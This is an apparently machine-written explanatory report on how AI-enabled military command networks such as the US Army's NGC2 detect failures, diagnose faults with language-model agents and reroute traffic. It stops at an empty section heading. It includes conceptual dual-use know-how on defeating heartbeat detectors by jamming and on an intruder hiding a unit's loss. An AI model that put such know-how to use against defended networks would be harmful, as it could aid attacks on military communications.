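# How AI-enabled military command networks detect damage, repair themselves and degrade gracefully

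## What a networked command system is and what damage does to it

A military command and control system is the people, procedures, computers and communications through which commanders follow events, make decisions and pass orders to their units. Many armed forces now run these systems over shared networks, so that a position reported from one vehicle can appear on the map of a distant headquarters. Such a network consists of nodes and the links between them. A node is any part that can fail as a unit, such as a radio, a server, a data centre or a whole command post. An enemy can bomb the nodes, jam the links or break into the software. Heat, mud and faulty parts can also cause damage.

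Self-healing means restoring service after damage without an operator ordering each step. Internet routers have done some of this for decades by sending traffic around broken links. A command network must also keep its data, software and AI models available on working machines that the surviving units can reach.

### The four layers of NGC2

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2) is a well-documented example. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), it replaces older systems that each served one function, such as artillery fire, logistics or airspace management, with one shared body of data. *Army Modernization* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the design as a stack of four layers.

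The transport layer moves data between users. It includes high-frequency radio, satellite channels that resist jamming, and mobile ad hoc radios, which relay each other's traffic without a fixed tower. The infrastructure layer supplies computing and storage, partly in the cloud and partly on machines that work without it. The data layer gives all applications a common place to read and publish data, and the Army expects it to share tactical information with the help of analytic and machine-learning services. The application layer holds the tools that soldiers see, including the common operating picture, which is a shared map of the terrain and the forces on it.

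Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, an Army acquisition official, described to reporters how a decision moves through this stack, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. Information enters the data layer, the applications present it to a commander, and the commander's decision goes out over the transport layer to the weapons or other equipment that will act on it.

The upper layers depend on the lower ones. A map may stop updating because the application has crashed, the server beneath it has lost power, or the radio link to the server has failed. The operator sees the same frozen map in each case. Of the roughly $3.3 billion that the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, about nine-tenths was for the lower layers. GAO counts $1.74 billion for transport and $1.21 billion for infrastructure.

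Sharing a data layer also means that one fault can reach both artillery and logistics. When they ran on separate systems, the loss of one could leave the other working. The usual protection is to spread the data layer over many machines. Anduril (2026), the defence technology company that leads work on this layer, describes such a design. Each vehicle, command post or suitably equipped soldier becomes a node on its Lattice Mesh, where programs publish information and other programs subscribe to it. The company says an exercise in early 2026 connected more than 65 such nodes among units in the field.

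### Where AI enters

Commanders use AI in a command system as a tool. In one scenario from the same exercise, a special operations unit passed a target to Army systems, and Lattice generated several possible responses. A commander reviewed them and chose one, and a Marine Corps rocket launcher unit then received the target. A poor suggestion at this stage does harm only if the commander accepts it.

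AI can also control the network itself by setting which route a message takes, which frequency a radio uses or which server runs a program. These settings can take effect without a person reviewing them. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) describes a civilian version in 5G mobile networks, where the RAN Intelligent Controller can use AI to allot radio spectrum, manage interference and hand users over between antennas. It warns that a faulty program in this controller could spread bad settings across the whole radio network.

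NGC2 includes private 5G among its links, but that alone does not show that an AI controls them. The closest example of such control in public accounts is the equipment that III Armored Corps began to receive in September 2026. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, lists tools that automatically manage network traffic, which could describe either fixed rules or machine learning. The AI that the Army and its suppliers have shown most openly in NGC2 is advisory. It is still relevant to repair because an AI tool needs a working server and fresh data, and a person or an automated system has to move it to another server when its own is lost.

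### Where NGC2 stands

The Army tested the full stack at division scale in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division spent ten days in the Mojave Desert for the exercise Project Convergence Capstone 6. On the last day, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale. Soldiers' reports were more mixed, and DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) describes overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data users needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Officials said that some components might go no further, but did not name them. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's statement.

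There is little public test evidence on how NGC2 would perform under heavy damage. Anduril reports that in one phase of its exercise, the Army shut off satellite and commercial communications and cut a unit's connection to higher headquarters, yet information still flowed locally well enough for the division to complete an electronic warfare targeting and fires sequence. This result is relevant, but it comes from the supplier and covers one phase of one exercise. According to GAO's summary, the Army's test command evaluated an event in January and February 2026 and found the transport layer resilient and effective, but noted that the event had not stressed it to its full capacity.

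*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how, in the July exercise, a simulation team of more than 100 people generated messages from imaginary units so that the network carried far more traffic than the troops on the ground could produce. A network that handles heavy traffic can still fail when its links fail, and fuller simulation of jammed, broken and intermittent links was still in development. The team's director hoped to have a better model of these effects by the next experiment.

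Since July the Army has moved unevenly from prototype to fielding. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer in June, and that Lockheed Martin, which had built a rival version, is now adapting Anduril's layer for the 25th Infantry Division. III Armored Corps is getting only transport and infrastructure for now. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the Army awarded nine companies a combined $93.6 million for a year's work on applications.

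I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is due to receive all four layers. Its commander said on 13 October that finishing by the end of fiscal 2027 (September 2027) depended on resources outside his control. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, adds that Congress had not yet settled the funding. Anduril gives a completion date of the end of 2027 but no fixed plan for the divisions after that, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule or life-cycle cost estimate for it. Units with the full stack will therefore have to work beside units with only part of it, or none, for some years.

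### What a strike, jamming and an intrusion do

When a strike removes a node, whatever ran there stops, any data stored only there is lost, and every link that passed through it ends. The wider effect depends on the node's position in the network. Losing one radio among twenty that can all hear each other may have almost no effect, but losing the only relay on a ridge can cause a partition, a split that leaves two groups of units working internally but unable to reach each other. Fixed networks also have critical points. Farooq and Zhu note that cut fibre or sabotage of roadside equipment can cause outages over a wide area. A standby helps only if it survives the strike, and it may be lost with the original in a correlated failure, where one cause takes out several nodes together. The strikes on data centres in 2026 showed that this can happen in practice.

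Jamming disrupts the link but leaves the node intact. The jammer transmits on the same frequencies as the radio, and the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Weak jamming destroys some messages. The radios resend them, which takes up capacity and delays even the messages that get through. Strong jamming blocks the link. Because the interference acts at the receiver, it may block only one direction, so that a battalion can hear its brigade but the brigade can't hear the battalion. It can also stop as suddenly as it began, when the jammer moves away or switches off.

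An intrusion may change how the software behaves while leaving every machine and link in working order. The harm depends largely on which machine the intruder takes. Many modern networks use a central controller, a program that sets the forwarding rules for all the switches beneath it. Farooq and Zhu point out that whoever captures the controller can divert, read or drop traffic, or disable whole sections of the network. The same controller would normally carry out repairs. An internal Army memo from 2025 warned about the security of an early NGC2 prototype.

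For the purpose of repair, engineers sort faults by what the other nodes observe, and not by cause:

- **Crash:** the node stops and sends nothing more.
- **Lost messages:** the node works, but some of what it sends or should receive never arrives.
- **Late messages:** the content is correct but comes after the time when it was useful, such as the position of an aircraft that has since moved on.
- **Byzantine fault:** the node keeps running but sends wrong or conflicting messages. A captured command post might tell one battalion that a bridge is open and another that it is down.

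A strike usually causes a crash, and jamming causes loss and delay, though neither match is exact. A damaged sensor may keep sending nonsense, which makes it Byzantine even without an intruder. An intruder may also keep a captured node silent so that it looks dead. An overheated radio looks dead to the node at the other end of the link too, but it comes back when it cools, perhaps with hour-old data.

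Different classes of fault need different remedies. After a crash, the sensible step is failover, which moves the service to a standby. If messages are lost, the network can resend them or use another path. If they are late, it may only need to wait or drop less urgent traffic. A Byzantine node that repeats its messages only produces more bad ones, so the other nodes have to compare its reports with independent ones and shut it out.

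### The repair loop

Software that repairs a network generally works in a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. This loop comes from autonomic computing, a research programme that IBM launched in 2001 and named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. *Architecting Adaptive Command and Control Systems with Autonomic Computing* (Franz, Rouff and Tekeoglu, 2025) applies autonomic computing to military command.

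Suppose a shell destroys the server in a brigade command post. The monitoring step collects measurements, such as regular "still here" signals from each machine, delays on each link and the load on each processor. The server's signals have stopped. In the analysis step, the system infers that the server has probably crashed, since the radio beside it still answers, and that the brigade has lost its map service and its targeting software. A surviving vehicle has enough computing power for the map but not for both programs, so the planning step assigns the map to that vehicle, sends targeting requests to division headquarters and holds back routine supply reports to free capacity on the link. The execution step starts the programs and changes the routes. Monitoring then resumes on the repaired network.

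The steps share a record of which nodes exist, what depends on what and which services matter most. If that record is out of date, an otherwise sound plan can send traffic to a machine that left the area yesterday. An error in diagnosis also carries into the plan, because the planning step does not recheck the diagnosis. According to GAO's summary of NGC2's requirements, the data layer should include services that monitor performance, identify problems and optimise the use of resources. This covers monitoring and analysis fairly well but leaves open how much of the planning and execution should be automated.

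The loop can run with three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the software carries out a plan only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the software proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the software acts without approval or supervision. The level may vary by action, so a network might reroute messages unsupervised but need a person's approval to move command of a brigade to another post.

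### Graceful degradation and how to measure it

Repair cannot always restore everything. In *Graceful Degradation*, Czarnecki and Chamberlain (2013) applied an older engineering idea to the design of command systems: a system should keep some capacity after critical parts fail, and should lose function only in proportion to the damage. For a command network, it helps to add that the system should give up functions in a chosen order, least important first, instead of all at once. For example, it would drop supply reports first, then the map, and only then the ability to send a cease-fire order.

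Their leading example is the cruiser USS San Francisco, which took 45 hits in a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942. A shell struck the bridge, and command passed to an alternate post. When another shell disabled that post, command returned to the bridge, which was then hit again. The acting commander still regained control of engines and steering, while the guns fired under local command. The ship's construction, its procedures for passing on command, and officers able to act on those procedures all made this possible. Czarnecki and Chamberlain also conclude that engineers who tune a system for efficiency tend to remove its duplicate parts, and with them its ability to absorb a shock.

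A common way to score resilience is to take average performance over the mission and divide it by normal performance. If T is the length of the mission, P(t) the performance at time t and P₀ the normal level, then

R = (1/T) × ∫ P(t)/P₀ dt, taken from 0 to T.

A score of 1 means the damage had no effect. For example, on a 60-minute mission, System A might fall to 40% of normal performance for 10 minutes and then recover fully, while System B might drop to 80% at the start and stay there.

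R(A) = (10 × 0.40 + 50 × 1.00) / 60 = 54/60 = 0.90

R(B) = (60 × 0.80) / 60 = 0.80

A has the better average. But if the mission is air defence and needs at least 60% of normal performance at every moment, only B succeeds, because A falls below that level for ten minutes, during which aircraft may get through. The average therefore has to be read together with the minimum, which is 0.40 for A and 0.80 for B. A total blackout of six minutes would also average 0.90, the same as A's longer, shallower fall. The average also depends on the length of the window. Measured over 24 hours instead of one, A averages 0.996, and the ten-minute failure has almost no effect on the result.

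Evaluators also have to choose what counts as performance. A measure that gives every message equal weight cannot detect graceful degradation, because a network that drops supply reports in order to deliver fire orders scores the same as one that loses the same number of messages at random.

### Who should direct the repair

Nearly everyone in this field accepts some automatic repair, but they disagree about how repairs should be planned and whether carrying them out should wait for approval. Some favour fixed rules, which people write in advance and can inspect. Others favour learned policies, which in machine learning are functions that map what the software observes to the action it takes. Training on simulated or recorded failures might prepare a policy for combinations of failures that no rule-writer foresaw. Some designers would rather let each cut-off unit reorganise on its own, since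 a network partition may separate it from any central planner, whether human or software. Others want people to direct at least the larger changes, because moving a command post or dropping a service alters what commanders can do.

These views can be combined, but they rest on different expectations. The value of fixed rules and standby equipment depends on how well their designers guessed which parts would fail together in wartime. Fast automatic repair is less attractive if the repairs can overload the surviving nodes and spread the failure. Learned policies have to cope with damage and attackers that were absent from their training. Whether a person or a machine plans a reorganisation, it matters whether anyone can check it before it takes effect, in the time a battle allows.

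## How a network decides that part of it has failed

A destroyed server can't report its own destruction, so the surviving nodes have to infer it, usually from messages that stop arriving. Engineers call the mechanism that does this a failure detector. It can take too long to notice a real failure, or it can treat a working node as failed, which is called a false suspicion. Until the network notices that a server is dead, fire requests sent to that server get no answer. After a false suspicion, the network may move a map service off a healthy machine, use scarce radio capacity to copy its data, and end up with two machines that both act as the original.

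### Heartbeats and timeouts

The simplest detectors use heartbeats, short messages that every node sends at a fixed interval to show that it is running. Another node, the monitor, restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer runs out, the monitor marks the sender as suspected of having failed. In a common variant, the monitor sends a ping and waits for an acknowledgement.

A short timeout finds crashes quickly but also reacts to ordinary message loss. Suppose a radio sends one heartbeat per second over a link that loses 30% of messages, each independently of the others. The chance that any three heartbeats in a row go missing is 0.3³, or 2.7%. For five in a row it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Waiting for five misses instead of three therefore removes most false suspicions but delays detection of a real crash by about two seconds.

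Even 2.7% is high, because the monitor repeats the test every second. On average, a new false suspicion would begin every 53 seconds under the three-miss rule and every ten minutes under the five-miss rule. A network with 100 such links would produce a false suspicion about every six seconds, even under the five-miss rule.

Jamming makes this worse because it destroys messages in bursts. A jammer that transmits for 6 seconds out of every 20 also removes 30% of the heartbeats, but six in a row. The table gives the share of time that the monitor would wrongly suspect a working radio.

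| Misses in a row before suspicion | Independent losses | Average time between false suspicions, independent losses | Bursts of 6 seconds in every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 53 seconds | 20% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.8 hours | 0% |

When losses come in bursts, the five-miss rule is wrong about 40 times as often as the calculation for independent losses predicts. A threshold of seven misses would be enough against this jammer, but its operator could defeat that threshold by making the bursts a second longer.

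In *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy for 13 failure detectors. They used four research machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium, which exchanged either 10 or 100 heartbeats per second for 24 hours in each setting. They replayed the recordings through ten of the detectors and simulated crashes by suppressing a node's messages. They ran the other three live because those detectors send their own probes or cooperate with each other.

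When a detector had to notice a crash within 100 milliseconds, the faster heartbeat cut the lowest achievable rate of false suspicions by 99%. With 500 milliseconds allowed, the slower heartbeat did slightly better. This matters for radios, because each heartbeat takes up capacity and gives the enemy a signal to locate. Allowing more time helped much more than sending heartbeats more often: at 100 heartbeats per second, extending the limit from 100 milliseconds to two seconds reduced the false-suspicion rate by a factor of about 150. No detector was best in every setting. Nobody was jamming these machines, so a battlefield link would probably produce worse figures.

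In one of the recordings, a working node was silent for 219.7 seconds, although 99.9% of the gaps in that recording were shorter than 68 milliseconds. The silence counted as a single false suspicion, so it barely changed the rate of mistakes, but it accounted for most of the time the detectors were wrong. The number of mistakes matters most if each suspicion triggers a failover, while the share of time spent wrong is more informative if a commander checks a status display from time to time.

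### Suspicion by degrees

A fixed timeout suits only one kind of link. Two seconds of silence is alarming on a fibre cable and normal on a satellite channel. The phi accrual detector, which Hayashibara and colleagues introduced in 2004, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number that rises as the silence continues:

φ(t) = −log₁₀ P(t)

Here P(t) is the probability that a heartbeat would still arrive after a silence of length t, estimated from the gaps between recent heartbeats. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a φ of 1 corresponds to a P(t) of 10%, a φ of 2 to 1% and a φ of 3 to 0.1%.

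If heartbeats on a link arrive one second apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, and the gaps follow a normal distribution, φ is 1.6 after 1.4 seconds of silence and 6.5 after two seconds. On a link with the same average gap but a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, φ reaches only 1.6 after two seconds. The same silence is therefore weaker evidence of failure where delays are common.

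Different programs can also act at different values of φ. At a low value, a network might send copies of urgent messages by a second route, which does little harm if the node turns out to be alive. It could wait for a much higher value before moving a headquarters' services elsewhere.

The φ value is only as reliable as the model of the gaps between heartbeats. According to *Dynamic IoT Choreographies* (2018), the phi detector is part of the Cassandra database and the Akka programming framework, and it always assumes a normal distribution. The distribution of real gaps has a much longer tail. In one of the recordings by Wang and colleagues, the average gap was 10.1 milliseconds, the standard deviation was 14.4, and one gap in a thousand exceeded 78 milliseconds. Under a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, the chance of such a gap would be about one in 700,000,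 which corresponds to a φ of 5.8. An operator who took that φ literally would underestimate the chance of a false alarm by a factor of about 700.

In war, adapting to the link may also make the network slower to notice a strike that follows jamming. Several bursts of jamming leave long gaps in the recent history, so the detector treats longer silences as normal.

### Asking other nodes

A monitor that receives no signal can't determine whether the sender, the link or its own receiver is at fault. SWIM, a 2002 protocol for tracking which members of a group are alive, handles this with indirect probes. Each node regularly picks another and pings it. If it gets no acknowledgement, it asks several other nodes to ping the same target and pass on any reply. It marks the target as suspected only if all of these attempts fail. Notice of the suspicion then spreads through the group with the ordinary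 traffic, and the other nodes remove the target unless it replies within a set time that it is alive.

Asking other nodes whether they can hear a silent one helps with the one-way links that jamming produces. If a brigade can't hear a battalion but a neighbouring battalion can, the neighbour's report keeps the brigade from wrongly suspecting that the silent battalion has failed. Asking doesn't help in a partition, where every node the brigade can reach is on the brigade's side of the split.

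The monitor itself may also be faulty. A headquarters with a jammed receiver gets no messages, so a simple failure detector there would flag the whole division as possibly failed. *Lifeguard* (2017), an extension of SWIM, makes nodes that are not receiving and processing the group's messages promptly wait longer before they declare another node failed. Independent reports from other members that the same node may have failed shorten the wait, and by default three reports reduce it to the minimum.

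Pooling evidence does not always improve accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one detector whose nodes shared their lists of suspects often made ten times as many mistakes as other detectors of similar speed. Because it ran live, the researchers couldn't tell how much of this was due to its design and how much to delays on the machines.

### Why no detector can be certain

Better tuning cannot eliminate false suspicion in an asynchronous network, where there is no upper limit on how long a message may take. Suppose a monitor declares a node dead after t seconds of silence. The node could still be alive, with its message arriving just after t. Until then, the monitor has received exactly what it would have received if the node were dead, so no rule can distinguish the two cases, whatever the value of t.

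Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that in an asynchronous network where even one node may crash, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the nodes will ever finish agreeing on a single value. The nodes may usually agree quickly, but there is always some order of delays that keeps them waiting for a message that may not come.

Chandra and Toueg responded in 1996 by asking how good an imperfect detector has to be. They defined two properties:

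- **Completeness:** every working node eventually suspects every crashed node, and goes on suspecting it.
- **Accuracy:** a limit on false suspicion. In the version that most practical detectors aim for, there comes a time after which no working node suspects another working node.

A failure detector is complete if it eventually suspects every failed node, and accurate if it eventually stops suspecting working ones. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting every node, or accurate by suspecting none. A detector with both is called "eventually perfect", written ◇P. It may make any number of mistakes at first, as long as they stop at some point.

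To build such a detector, engineers have to assume that delays will eventually stay below some limit, even if nobody knows the limit in advance. A jammer can break that assumption for as long as it transmits. The guarantee also sets no deadline, so a detector can satisfy it and still be wrong throughout a battle. Repair procedures therefore have to remain safe when a working node is wrongly suspected of failure. This is one reason many systems require a quorum, a minimum number of nodes in agreement, before a standby takes over.

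### Silent units, partial failures and stale data

Military units sometimes stop transmitting on purpose, because an enemy can locate a radio by its signal. A heartbeat detector would report them as destroyed. Pinging them would be worse, since an automatic reply would reveal their position. A network can allow for this with a separate state for planned silence. The unit announces when it will next report, and the detector suspends its timer until then. Meanwhile the unit can still receive orders and data. This slows detection. If a strike destroys a unit at a random moment during six hours of planned silence, the loss goes undetected for three hours on average. An intruder who could enter a false period of silence could also hide the loss of a unit.

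In a partial failure, also called a gray failure, a node keeps sending heartbeats but can no longer do its job. The heartbeat often comes from a small program that needs little memory and no disk, so it may continue normally on a server whose disk returns errors. A stronger check tests the service from end to end, for example by sending a dummy position report and measuring how long it takes to appear on a distant map. Such tests use capacity and cover only the path that the dummy report takes. And if every server's check depends on the same database, one database fault makes all the servers appear to have failed at once.

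An AI service can appear to work even when its data is out of date. Suppose a vehicle runs a model that recommends targets, and its link to the shared data layer drops. The model can keep producing recommendations from the last positions it received, in the same format and with the same confidence. After 20 minutes, a column moving at 30 km/h could be 10 km from its last reported position. Neither a heartbeat nor a test of the model would expose the problem, because the model is processing its old inputs correctly.

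The check therefore has to cover the data as well as the software. Each report needs the time of the observation, and each kind of data needs a maximum age. The position of an enemy tank may expire in minutes, while the load limit of a bridge can stay valid for months. When data exceeds its maximum age, the program can display a warning or withhold its recommendation. Sensors also need to send regular "nothing seen" messages, because an empty map could otherwise mean a quiet sector or a failed sensor. These checks depend on synchronized clocks, and many military systems take their time from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam.

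### Learned anomaly detection and false alarms

Heartbeats can't expose a captured node that keeps sending them. One approach to such Byzantine faults is anomaly detection, in which a model learns normal traffic, processor load and delays from recordings and raises an alarm when current measurements differ. According to Farooq and Zhu, some telecom operators are experimenting with AI that analyses traffic flows for signs of rerouting attacks or malicious congestion. They add that such systems often react only after the event, and that nobody has yet found a way to guarantee resilience against a deliberate attacker.

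A detector of this kind can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because compromised nodes are rare. Suppose one node in 1,000 is compromised, and the detector catches 99% of compromised nodes and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. In a network of 1,000 nodes it will flag the compromised node almost every time, along with about ten of the 999 healthy ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

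Cutting off every flagged node would remove roughly ten working nodes for each intruder. If the detector scanned the network every hour, it would raise about 240 false alarms a day.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the starting figures. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, half of the alarms would be real. If the enemy had compromised one node in 20, 84% of the original detector's alarms would be real. Battle can raise the false-alarm rate, because traffic under fire looks unlike the peacetime recordings. With one compromised node in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

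If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the node, the chance that the node is compromised rises from 9% to 91%. But this holds only if the detectors make their mistakes independently, and two programs that read the same delayed traffic probably don't. It is better to confirm the alarm with different evidence, for example by asking the node to prove its identity or by comparing its reports with a neighbour's. A network can take these steps after a weak alarm and isolate the node only after a strong one.

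Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict when the next heartbeat will arrive. Wang and colleagues point out that existing proposals don't include proof that such detectors meet any of Chandra and Toueg's definitions. They also argue that beating one older detector is weak evidence of progress, because the best conventional detector changes with the conditions.

### Can language models find the cause?

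A network can detect a failure without identifying its cause. One faulty setting may set off hundreds of alarms, and the repair loop's planning step depends on finding that setting. Several benchmarks now test whether agents built on large language models can diagnose such failures in commercial cloud software. Most use Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines and restarts them when they stop.

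Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests AI agents on 335 failures in three enterprise systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. For each failure, the agent has to search a 30-minute window and identify the faulty component, the cause, the starting time (to within a minute), or a combination of these. The best agent in January 2025 got 11.34% of cases fully right. By July 2026, the best published results were between 34% and 47%, depending on the system, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026). The agent that achieved those results used a knowledge base of rules for handling faults, and scored only 10% to 16% without it.

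In each of the 59 tasks in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), an agent examines a stored snapshot of a Kubernetes incident and has to name the components that caused it. An answer that misses any true cause scores zero, and naming wrong components lowers the score, so an agent can't succeed by naming every component. The best model at launch in May 2026 scored 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2% and Step 5 Preview second with 55.6%. Longer investigations did not produce better answers at launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%.

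Testing whether an agent can repair a system requires a running system rather than a snapshot. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in a running system, 34 of them taken from ITBench and an earlier live benchmark, AIOpsLab. Across the combinations of agent and model, the rate of correct diagnosis ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and the rate of successful repair from 40.4% to 78.5%.

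When the researchers added brief, unrelated faults, every combination diagnosed fewer problems correctly. Claude Code, the best at diagnosis, fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to seize on the first plausible anomaly, and some then dismissed evidence of the real cause. A command network under attack would have many such distractions.

The agents also struggled with problems unlike those in older benchmarks. On 13 new problems, without the added distractions, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28.2% of runs, compared with 60.8% on the older ones. In one of the new problems, reads from a disk failed intermittently, a partial failure of the kind that health checks miss. In three runs each, Claude Code and a specialised repair agent blamed the application's own code, and neither proposed checking the disk.

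A correct diagnosis may also rest on little evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded faults in two applications and checked which evidence each model had collected. The best accuracy was 78% on one application and 68% on the other. GPT-5 named the right cause without completing the supporting investigation in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second. Agents on SREGym also repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed, sometimes because a familiar remedy happened to work. In a command network, restarting a program might clear the symptom of an intrusion but leave the intruder in place.

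Slow diagnosis limits what these agents can replace. On SREGym, they took between two and eleven minutes on average to reach a diagnosis, while a heartbeat detector reacts in seconds. *EviRCA* (2026) proposes that fixed procedures detect anomalies and extract the evidence, leaving only the final reasoning to a language model. It argues that letting a model search raw records freely is expensive and gives unstable results.

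Scores on cloud software may not predict performance on a military network. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that simplified tests can overstate performance, and *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) cautions engineers against assuming the overall winner is best for their own system. The agents in these benchmarks can also query records from across the system, whereas a damaged command network may deliver only some of those records and an intruder may have altered others.

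Knowing the particular system seems to help a good deal with diagnosis. Gopal and Krishnan extracted diagnostic rules from past failures in one deployment and gave them to an agent working on a second deployment with the same layout. The share of cases it got fully right rose from 14.10% to 35.90%, while hand-written rules raised it to 24.36%. This required past failures with known causes. A command network could collect these in exercises, but it would have few examples of the damage a capable enemy causes.

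## The case for repair by fixed rules

Many repairs don't need a diagnosis. A radio that has lost contact with its neighbour can send traffic by another route whether the cause was a shell, a jammer or a flat battery. A rule for doing this may fill only a page of code. It always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can replay a failure and see what the rule does. For some rules, mathematicians have also proved what will happen under every attack of a given type.

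### Baran's network

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, applied this approach to military communications in the early 1960s. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. He defined survivability as the percentage of stations that survive the attack and can still reach the largest group of survivors. If an attack on 100 stations leaves working groups of 50, 15 and 5, the score is 50%, although 70 stations still work. He chose this strict measure because he wanted to know how many stations could still operate together.

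His redundancy level is the number of links in a network divided by the smallest number that would join all the stations. A level-one network has that minimum, and a level-two network has twice as many links. In a large grid, a station away from the edge has twice as many links as the level number, so it connects to six others at level three and eight at level four.

Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations in which every station had the same chance of destruction. Networks with few spare links broke apart under light attack. At a redundancy level of about three, nearly all the stations that survived even a very heavy attack could still reach the main group. Baran (1965) concluded in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* that a level of three or four keeps communications good with perhaps half the stations destroyed, and that further links add little. Each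 network withstood increasingly heavy attacks up to a point and then deteriorated rapidly, so its designers still had to estimate how hard the enemy would hit it.

These results assume that the stations can find any path that survives. Baran compared this with a more common method, in which engineers choose three separate paths in advance for each pair of stations. Suppose each path runs through five other stations, and a share s of all stations survives. The chance that at least one path still works is

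1 − (1 − s⁵)³

This is 93% if the attack destroys a tenth of the stations, 42% if it destroys three-tenths and only 9% if it destroys half. In Baran's simulation, too, prepared paths did much worse than freely chosen ones, even when stations or links were only slightly unreliable. Much of the benefit of spare links therefore depends on having a rule for finding a path after the damage.

### Hot-potato routing

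Baran's rule for finding paths uses short, standard blocks of data. Each block carries its sender's address and a "handover number", which starts at zero and rises by one whenever a station passes the block on. If a block from station E arrives over link 1 with a handover number of 7, E is about seven steps away by that link. Each station keeps a table of these numbers, with a row for every other station and a column for each of its own links.

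To send a block to E, a station chooses the link with the lowest number in E's row. If that link is busy or destroyed, the station immediately uses the next best one. Baran called this "hot-potato" routing because a station passes on each block as fast as it can. No station has a map of the whole network, and the network has no central controller for an enemy to destroy.

The table also has to forget routes that no longer exist. Each new measurement therefore moves the old entry part of the way towards it:

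new entry = old entry + K × (measured number − old entry)

With K = 0.6, one block that took ten steps raises an entry of 4 to 7.6, and a second such block raises it to about 9.0. A high K makes the network react quickly to damage but also gives more weight to a single misleading measurement.

Boehm and Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications II*, simulated this rule on a network of 49 stations. The stations started with no information about the network but were routing traffic efficiently within about one simulated second. The network could carry about half its maximum load without paths or delays becoming much longer. Boehm and Baran concluded that a network using the rule could suffer many breaks and then quickly relearn its routes over the surviving links.

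The simulation also exposed mistakes in the rule. Under some conditions, two stations passed a message back and forth instead of sending it on. Boehm and Baran found this by following a single message, and they changed the switching rule to stop it. In a sample run they printed, the network dropped about 1% of messages because they had taken too many steps. Their colleague J. W. Smith later reduced the number of very long paths by briefly holding back new traffic at the stations where it entered. Because the rule was short, the programmers could trace each fault to a particular instruction and correct it fairly easily.

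Hot-potato routing is vulnerable to one-way jamming. The handover numbers measure the path from E, but the station uses them to choose a path to E. Baran assumed that links work equally well in both directions. If a jammer blocks only one direction, the station may use the table to choose a link on which it can receive E's traffic but cannot send.

### How radio meshes recompute routes

Modern mobile radio networks usually check that a link works in both directions. In the Optimized Link State Routing protocol (OLSR), a public design from 2003, each radio regularly broadcasts a short "hello" message listing the neighbours it can hear. If a battalion's radio receives the brigade's message and finds itself on the list, it treats the link as working both ways. Selected radios then spread lists of working links through the network. Every radio uses these lists to build a map and calculate the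 shortest path to each destination.

Suppose a company reaches its brigade through one relay, and a shell destroys the relay. Under OLSR's default settings, radios send hello messages every two seconds and drop a neighbour after six seconds of silence, so the company's radio may keep sending messages to the dead relay for several seconds. It then removes the link from its map and calculates another route, perhaps through two neighbouring companies, without needing a separate instruction for the loss of that relay. The calculation is fast, so most of the delay comes from detecting the failure.

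While news of the damage spreads, radios may have different maps, so one may send a message to a second radio, which sends it straight back. A limit on the number of steps keeps the message from circulating forever, much like the maximum handover number in Boehm and Baran's simulation.

Babel, another public protocol, prevents these loops with a stricter rule. A radio accepts a neighbour's route only if the neighbour's distance to the destination is shorter than any distance the radio has advertised. The distances therefore shrink at each step along a chain of radios following this rule, so the chain can't lead back to its start. However, a radio may have to reject the only surviving route until the destination sends a new sequence number, which resets the comparison.

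### Adding links after a loss

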